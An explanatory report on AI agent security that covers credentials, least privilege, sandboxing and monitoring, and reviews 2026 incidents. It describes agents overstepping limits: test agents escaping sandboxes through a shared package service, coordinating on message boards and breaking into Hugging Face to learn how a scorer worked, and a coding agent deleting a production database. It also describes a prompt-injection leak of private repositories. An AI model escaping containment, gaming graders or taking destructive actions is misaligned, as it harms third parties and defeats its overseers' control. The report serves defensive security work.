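# Frontier AI security beyond the model weights: permissions, data access, monitoring and IT integration

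## What surrounds the model weights

Frontier AI security means protecting the most capable AI models, and the computer systems they run on, against theft, misuse and failure. Much of the early work centred on the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Companies have since begun to build AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent reads files, runs programs and sends messages through accounts its operator has set up, and it can do serious damage through those accounts even while the weights remain untouched on the developer's servers.

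The operating environment is everything around the weights that determines what an agent can reach: accounts, permissions, data, networks, monitoring and connected systems. Most of it is ordinary information technology that predates language models.

### The parts of a working system

The weights are a very large file that does nothing on its own. Software loads the file onto specialised chips, feeds text in and gets text out. An agent also needs a runtime, a program that gives the model a task, carries out any action requested in the reply, adds the result to the text and feeds it all back in. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

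The tools are ordinary programs with defined inputs that do things such as write a file, search the web or run a command. The model only produces text that requests a tool, and the runtime carries out the request. Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system and so gives access. The data stores behind these credentials include code repositories, customer databases and the agent's own saved notes. A careful operator runs the tools in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting other systems. The operator also limits outbound access, the network routes by which a system can send data or requests to the outside. Each of these parts can log what it did.

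Pirch and colleagues compare the arrangement to an operating system, with the model as the untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core program that decides who may access which file. An instruction to the agent such as "never delete anything" only makes some outputs more likely than others, and later text can override it. A permission check in the runtime or the database holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the check is properly separate from what it checks. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined lacked this separation, because file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. They studied agents that people install on their own machines and extend with third-party add-ons. They excluded coding agents because vendors control those more tightly, so the result may not apply to them.

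The loop is much the same there. Suppose an online shop rounds sales tax wrongly and an engineer assigns the bug to a coding agent. The runtime first checks that her account is allowed to start tasks, and logs her name and the time. It fetches the bug report with a token for the company's issue tracker, and the tracker records the read. It then uses read permission on the repository to copy the shop's code into a sandbox, and the repository's host records the copy. Next, the model requests to search the code and change one file. This requires write permission only inside the sandbox, and the runtime records each request and result in its transcript.

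The agent then runs the tests, which requires permission to execute programs. If the tests need a missing software library, the agent also uses outbound network access, which leaves an entry in the network log. The tests need sample orders too, so the runtime presents a database credential. If that credential opens a test copy, the database logs a few queries about invented customers, but if somebody has reused it for the live database, the same queries reach real customers' records. The agent then uses write permission on the repository to upload its change for review. After a colleague approves the change, a separate release system with its own credential deploys the new code and records who approved it.

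People granted each of these permissions beforehand, sometimes for another purpose, and none came from the model weights. The records are spread across half a dozen systems. The database log shows a valid query from a valid account, and only the runtime's transcript links that query to a tax bug.

### RAND's case for guarding the weights

The standard work on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. RAND asked what it would take to stop attackers from stealing, copying or mimicking the weights of frontier models, and interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

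RAND gave two reasons for defending the weights in particular. First, they concentrate the value of the data, research and computing power that went into them, with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough chips to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). He also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Second, weights are more practical to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. A file measured in terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and few employees need to read it freely.

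The authors then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribery to attacks on out-of-date software, and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection a system needs against one of those classes.

| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand | A measure that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs for sensitive assets |
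| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Storage of weights on servers only, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted software interface as the only route to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

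These levels are expert judgements about outcomes, and they become less certain at higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Even the middle of the scale seems hard to reach. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 in which two unnamed people put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, but it doesn't support the idea that developers have finished securing model weights.

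Some of RAND's measures against theft would also restrain an agent. For example, least privilege, the rule that a user or program holds only the permissions its task needs, already appears at SL1. But RAND assessed every measure by its effect on theft. It deliberately excluded the integrity and availability of the model and the misuse of legitimate interfaces, and it ended by calling for work on the parts of AI systems beyond their weights.

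*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes up that call by applying RAND's method to research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories and so can't be locked up as a single file. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five parallel levels. Its main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge among people who need only part of it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, instead proposes a national effort to reach the top of the original scale.

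*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the update that comes closest to addressing agents. It was written for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers research, software, model inputs and model outputs as well as weights, and it aims to protect their integrity and availability as well as their secrecy. It also classes a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. This first version contains no measures specific to that threat, on the grounds that defences against hostile states already cover much of it. The design has no external network connections, and experiments that AI models conduct run in confined environments away from the enclaves that hold the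 weights. This isolation limits how far an agent's actions can reach, but it does not settle which records the agent may delete inside the perimeter.

### Safe weights and a deleted database

Protecting the weights keeps an outsider from obtaining the model, but it does very little to limit what the model can reach once an authorised user has set it to work. The weights of openly published models are free to download, and in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Yet a company that builds an agent on one of these models still chooses the agent's credentials, and narrow credentials still limit what the agent can reach.

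The opposite case, with closed weights and loosely controlled credentials, arose in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting the storage volume that held the live customer database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

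Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, such as ones limited to a single project, but the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which to pick. Crane complained that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea that it could delete data. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, although the same action in the web dashboard came with a 48-hour period in which users could change their mind. Because the request and the token were both valid, Railway's systems treated the deletion like any other request.

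Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, lists the backups as deleted and the data loss as significant. Computing also reports that the backups disappeared with the volume, and that PocketOS worked from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data two days later. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in any case, and that the customer has all its data back. Both he and Computing report the recovery, so the lasting harm was probably lost time and emergency labour. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface now also wait 48 hours.

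Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied or altered the weights of Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Anthropic had fully met SL5, the database would still have been deleted. The model's behaviour contributed, since an agent that stopped to ask would have done no harm. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it produced text that cites a standing rule against destructive commands. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though it fits what Pirch and colleagues say about written instructions. But whatever the model's output, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it reversible.

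### Operational risk and where it arises

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and many people online blamed PocketOS. Banking supervisors would class such a loss as operational risk, whoever was at fault. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree common standards, defined operational risk in its 2004 Basel II framework as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The committee wanted banks to hold capital against operational risk separately from credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) and market risk (prices moving against the bank).

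The PocketOS deletion fits this definition fairly well. The token was issued through a process, somebody left it on a machine, the interface had no delay, and an outside supplier was partly responsible for the failure. For AI systems, though, "loss" has to include harm to third parties. A bank's supervisor asks mainly what the bank stands to lose, but much of the harm here fell on car-rental firms that had never chosen to use an agent.

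Who can reduce the risk depends on where the model runs. RAND distinguished five environments for protecting weights: training, research, internal deployment, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. For operational risk, these can be grouped into three settings according to who grants the permissions.

During training and evaluation, the developer's researchers grant the model its permissions. They sometimes test for dangerous abilities, which means relying heavily on the sandbox to contain the model. OpenAI models were in internal testing when they attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

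Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its own work. An agent deployed this way works alongside the people building the next model, and its accounts may give it access to source code, research results and training infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's economic value to come from internal deployment. An agent with wide enough permissions could also move the weights itself, which makes weight theft harder to distinguish from misuse of authority.

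The developer of a model controls the weights and any safeguards it has trained into the model or placed around it. The customer decides which accounts and data to connect to it, and suppliers such as Railway decide what a given credential can do. A customer that runs the model on its own premises also has to guard the weights.

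## The incidents of 2026 and the controls that failed

PocketOS, a customer, had left an overly powerful token within an agent's reach. The larger incidents of 2026 began with AI developers, mostly while they were testing how well new models can attack computer systems. The best documented is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI-sharing platform. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, Hugging Face has published two accounts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how the agents behaved.

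### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software weakness into a working break-in. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to find out which safeguards the model needs. It left out the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. One of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups of agents.

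Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI hosted a copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, which could fetch packages from the internet for them. Many of the sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it was missing, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents were using the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced it to the run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent activity continued until Artifactory went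 down late on 4 July.

OpenAI discovered only then how far the agents had got. It took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weak points it knew about. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet through another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. By the afternoon of 8 July, they also had a new message board.

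On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face production server, which handles real users' requests. In under 13 hours they went from that single server to administrator-level access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. They also proposed a change to one of the repositories, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, as saying that the agent only simulated destructive commands to cloud services.

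Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut the agents off on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

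Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts tied to Artifactory. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

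The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were after. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded that they wanted the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

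### Checking the reported scale

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Dubach added up the daily totals and got 17,613. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, just under four and a half days. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face, and before that they worked from a machine elsewhere. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed. The count covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total is probably higher.

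The figure of 41 production servers comes from OpenAI and counts machines on which the agents ran their own code. OpenAI also reported the 956 secrets, but these were read in a separate incident. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read the passwords, keys and other secrets from a central store. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

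METR found roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were at most a few per cent of the total.

METR's review was independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. METR did not examine the break-in to OpenAI's own systems or check OpenAI's report.

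The evidence for the 956 secrets, the 41 servers and the history of missed alerts therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself, but the company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Its account of the missed alerts also seems credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack largely from its own logs and from files it recovered from the agents' outside base. Its account agrees with OpenAI's on the main dates and the general path, which makes the central story fairly solid. It is less neutral about the damage, which the company has an obvious interest in being small. In the timeline quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets.

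### The controls that failed at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI separated the sandboxes but connected them all to the same package service, Artifactory. METR understands that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. The agents wrote notes on the first message board using permissions that OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to break in. As a result, agents that should have worked alone shared tools and stolen credentials. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached individually.

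On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls initially blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet from its sandbox. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch packages. A sandbox's isolation therefore also depends on what the services it can reach are connected to. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment.

The agents then used stored credentials to get much further. At Hugging Face, a server that processed uploaded datasets held secrets that gave access to cloud accounts, other clusters and private code. In the account that skybrian quotes, the company lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among its weaknesses, and adds that a capable human attacker could have exploited the same flaws. Narrower credentials would have let the agents reach much less from that first server, though they would not have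 kept the agents off it.

OpenAI had a similar problem. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for Artifactory. They left a copy of the key material in a part of the service that anyone with access could read without logging in. OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft, so nobody removed the copy. On 19 July, agents in an unrelated run found it and used it to make themselves administrators. They then used tokens stored on a machine they had taken over to open the central store, which held 956 secrets.

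An unpatched machine also contributed on 19 July. Its version of Linux had a flaw that had recently become public, and agents used it to get from a container, a confined space for running software, to the machine underneath. From there they moved through connected systems. Better patching would have slowed the spread inside OpenAI, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on flaws in Artifactory that were unknown at the time and had no patch.

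OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. A team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The 27 June alert came two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, and the outage in early July exposed an administrator-level break-in. Yet evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know then about the message board or its significance. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

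The alert on 19 July led responders to act, but too late to protect the secrets. It came at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

### Open routes and overcome barriers

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. It found six runs in which the models had broken into the systems of a total of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that the machines were online.

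In four of the runs, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

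The earliest of these runs was in April, and Anthropic found all three incidents on 23 and 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The models in these tests left through an open route, a path that no control blocks, even if people believe one does. OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier, a control that worked until a model found a way past it. The PocketOS agent used an open route, as in the Anthropic case, because its token was valid for what it did.

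The difference matters mostly for prevention. Testers can usually find an open route by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a test begins. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. At OpenAI, a simple check would probably have found no open route, since the sandbox did refuse direct connections. Stopping OpenAI's agents required either a second barrier without the same flaw or someone watching who was ready to halt the test.

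Anthropic itself draws this contrast, and it has an interest in doing so because a misconfigured test is less alarming than a model that breaks out. In practice the two overlap. OpenAI's agents used many routes that were already open. The first notes required no special access, the 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset, and the agents' outside base was an application that another customer ran on the cloud service Modal without requiring a login. The contrast also covers only how the models got out of the test. Once out, the Claude models overcame barriers at the three organisations, although some were as weak as a poor password.

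### Cases disclosed since August

Meta was affected as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in July and August in which agents from the three developers reached the systems of real organisations. If Hugging Face counts as one and Anthropic's incidents as three, that leaves one for Meta. Cross describes all five as escapes from test environments, but an agent could escape either by using an open route or by overcoming a barrier. Anthropic's cases were clearly open routes, so the term does not show how Meta's agents got out.

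Outside testers saw similar behaviour. Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported in early August that agents built on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

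According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files to it. Australia was conducting a forensic investigation at the end of September. YAC News is a small outlet, but a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November also mentions Australian government websites. Neither account establishes which control failed.

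California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that most of the company's incidents never became public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents, about a third. The complaint names RubyGems, a public code registry, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among those affected. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI allegedly notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, in some cases reaching employees' personal data. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected security and says that all large developers face such risks. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

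In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating an even larger number of security incidents, in the tens of thousands. This can hardly be the same kind of count as the one in the lawsuit. It may include harmless events, or many events from a single test, so it is a poor guide to how often agents have broken into anything.

One of the alleged cases happened after OpenAI had tightened its research environment. On 20 September, according to the complaint as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, an improvement since the summer, but nothing stopped the run automatically. It continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

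On 20 October about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research firm using another company's model, began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article based on reporting by BleepingComputer, explains that Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents behave when a task is impossible. It had told them to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and never to give up.

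Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. Over three hours, it recorded 487 messages, more than 200 attempts to open its evaluation logs and 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. The agents could reach the live site from the start. When the researchers later moved the experiment to a local copy, some agents got around that barrier and returned to the live site. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

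Detection took from minutes to about three months. The longest delay was in Anthropic's tests, where the route had been open throughout.

| Case and setting | Route out | Failed control | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, during training and tests, May to July | Open for the first notes, overcome barrier for internet access | Shared service and credential; warnings not escalated | OpenAI staff, later its monitoring | Staff saw signs in late May; OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
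| Hugging Face, during an OpenAI test, 8 to 13 July | Overcome barrier | Outbound access through the package service; broad credentials at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut access after about two and a half days; OpenAI made the link 12 days after the agents got out |
| OpenAI's research infrastructure, during tests, 19 July | Both | Exposed key material, stored tokens, unpatched machine | OpenAI's monitoring | About five and a half hours from the alert to the start of the shutdown |
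| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests with Irregular, from April | Open route | Outbound access that both companies believed was closed | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest case |
| Outside chatbot, during an OpenAI training run, 20 September (alleged) | Overcome barrier | Sandbox; no automatic stop | OpenAI | Minutes to detect, two more hours to stop |
| Australian government server, OpenAI agent | Unclear | Under investigation in late September | Unclear | Unclear |
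| Epoch AI's website, during a Trajectory Labs experiment, 20 October | Open route, then overcome barrier | Unrestricted access to the live site | Epoch AI | Noticed while the agents were still active |

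## Permissions and delegated authority

Whether a system carries out an agent's request depends on identity, authentication and authorisation. An identity is the name a system uses for a person or program, such as an employee's account or the account of a nightly backup job. Authentication checks that the sender of a request holds that identity, usually with a credential. Authorisation determines what that identity may do. At PocketOS the token was genuine, so authentication worked, but authorisation failed.

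The usual rule for authorisation is least privilege, which means granting no more permissions than the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Few organisations come close to following it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Setting up permissions afresh for each task would take too much staff time, so companies grant them by role and leave them in place.

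With human staff, most excess permissions do little harm because nobody uses them. That assumption is less safe for agents. In another study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, researchers gave 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Borrowed authority and the agent's own account

An agent can act with its user's authority or have its own account. Using the user's authority is easier to set up, since the user only has to log in or paste a token, but the agent can then do everything the token allows. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. In a reported attack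 on this kind of set-up, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would not have let the agent do the user's next task, which was to fix a failing build.

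An agent can also gain authority that nobody meant to give it. Programs often read passwords and keys from the settings of the machine they run on, and an agent that can run commands there can read them too. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent accessed such secrets in all ten runs. After Goel removed them from the environment, it accessed none and still completed its task every time. The experiment is tiny and the scenario artificial, but the fix had almost no downside.

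If an agent has its own account, administrators can tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and they can restrict or close the account without locking out a person. However, an agent that serves a whole company tends to accumulate all the access its various users need. It also has to be available at any hour, which encourages administrators to issue credentials that last for months. Anyone who finds such a credential can use it until somebody revokes it, and Hugging Face listed long-lived credentials among its weaknesses after the July attack.

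A shared account also creates what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a saleswoman may not open the folder where the personnel department plans redundancies, but the company's assistant can search it because that department also uses the assistant. She asks the assistant what changes are planned for her team, and it requests the file with its own credential. The request doesn't identify her, so the file server confirms only that the assistant's account may read the file, and the answer appears on her screen. Goel describes the same pattern with developers who obtain source code through a company agent, and points out that it makes a stolen employee account more valuable to a thief.

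The usual remedy is an on-behalf-of token, a credential that identifies the user the agent is working for, so that the file server can apply that user's permissions. The saleswoman's request would then fail. Goel notes that companies need extra infrastructure to manage these tokens and that narrowly scoped tokens can interrupt legitimate work. On-behalf-of tokens also bring back the problem of inheritance, because the agent can open everything the employee can. It is safer to allow a request only when both the user and the agent have permission to make it.

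Limiting an agent's own permissions still leaves a gap, because the agent can trigger other systems. A coding agent may run in a tight sandbox and still be able to start the company's release pipeline, which holds credentials for the live service. Goel calls this privilege amplification. An administrator who reviewed only the agent's account would miss this risk.

### Permissions that are safe only apart

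A company might use an agent to handle subscription renewals. The agent needs to know when contracts end, so the database administrator lets it read customer records. That permission alone doesn't let it change the records or send them outside the company. The agent also has to send reminders, so the mail administrator lets it email outside addresses. The mail account on its own exposes nothing confidential. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the agent email a customer's record to a stranger. It might do this because it mixes up two customers, or because somebody planted an instruction in a message to the company.

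Reviewing permissions one at a time can't reveal risks that arise only when an agent holds two permissions together. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent with 15 possible permissions needs 15 individual reviews, but those permissions form 105 pairs and more than 32,000 possible sets.

The company could split the work between two agents, one that reads records and one that sends email. This helps only if the first has no way of passing records to the second. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, therefore analyses what agents can do together. He places all of an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, its divisions below and individual systems at the ends. He then defines a distance between any two actions on different resources:

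distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if the only unit that contains both is the whole organisation. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that reflects the more sensitive of the two resources. Each further level the resources share divides the distance by four.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent may combine two actions whose distance exceeds a set limit. The actions of any other agents it can influence count as its own.
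- The organisation must have explicitly allowed every significant influence of one agent on another. Influence requires that one agent can write to something the other reads, or that the two can exchange messages.
- No two connected agents may form a dangerous partnership, for example one in which the first can approve access that the second then uses.

Suppose the customer database belongs to the Operations division and has an F of 1.75, while the mail server belongs to the Corporate division and has an F of 1. Only the whole organisation contains both, so the distance is 1.75 / 2, or 0.875. Under the limit of 0.5 that Parisel uses in his worked example, the renewals agent breaks the first condition. But the result depends on the organisation chart as well as on where data can go. If the mail server also belonged to Operations, the distance would fall to about 0.22 and the agent would meet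 the condition, although it could leak the same records.

Splitting the work between two agents exposes another weakness. Suppose the first agent can read the database and write to a queue in Operations that nobody has marked as sensitive, while the second can read the queue and send email. The first agent's two actions are about 0.22 apart and the second's are exactly 0.5 apart, so both agents stay within the limit. The theory measures influence through a shared resource by comparing what the first agent can write with what the second can read. Both are the queue, so the measured influence is zero. Customer records can therefore leave the company even though the arrangement meets all three conditions. The check would catch this if someone had labelled the queue as confidential, or if the agents could message each other directly.

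Parisel presents the theory as a way to find configurations that deserve review, and says it depends on accurate labels. He has not yet tested it on a real organisation. He also acknowledges it ignores the type of operation, so reading a database and deleting it are at distance zero from each other. The method is probably most useful for getting administrators from different departments to look at the same agent together.

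The permissions an agent held earlier in a session also matter. If the renewals agent gives up database access before it gets email access, it never holds both permissions at once, but the records it read are still in its context, the text it is working from. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the system issuing credentials should keep a record of what an agent has handled during a session. Once the agent has had access to both untrusted text and sensitive data, the system would deny it any way to send data outside until the session ended and its context had been discarded. This would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner made an exception.

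### Granting permissions for one task

Role-based permissions have to cover everything an employee might do in a year. An agent, however, usually receives its task as text, which software can read before the work starts. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) therefore proposes permissions that last for a single task.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a page in the company's internal wiki. The system first looks up her department's ceiling, a fixed list of the permissions that an agent working for an engineer may hold. A separate program, the classifier, then uses her request to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. Risky permissions, such as reading a database, require a higher score than harmless ones. The system keeps only the permissions that are within the ceiling and score high enough, then applies rules against dangerous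 combinations. In this example, that leaves permission to read the wiki, although the ceiling allows a dozen other tools. A credential service issues the matching credential and withdraws it when the task finishes or runs out of time.

Noyan gives the agent no role in setting its own permissions because a compromised agent could invent reasons for needing more. The classifier sees only the task description, so a malicious web page the agent reads later can't widen its permissions. An attacker who can alter the description itself could still obtain any permissions up to the department's ceiling, except the forbidden combinations.

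People often don't know at the start what access a task will require. An agent investigating a fault may begin with the bug report, then need the source code, and then need to run a program to reproduce the problem. The system must either stop the agent at each stage until more access is granted or grant all of it in advance, which moves back towards role-based permissions.

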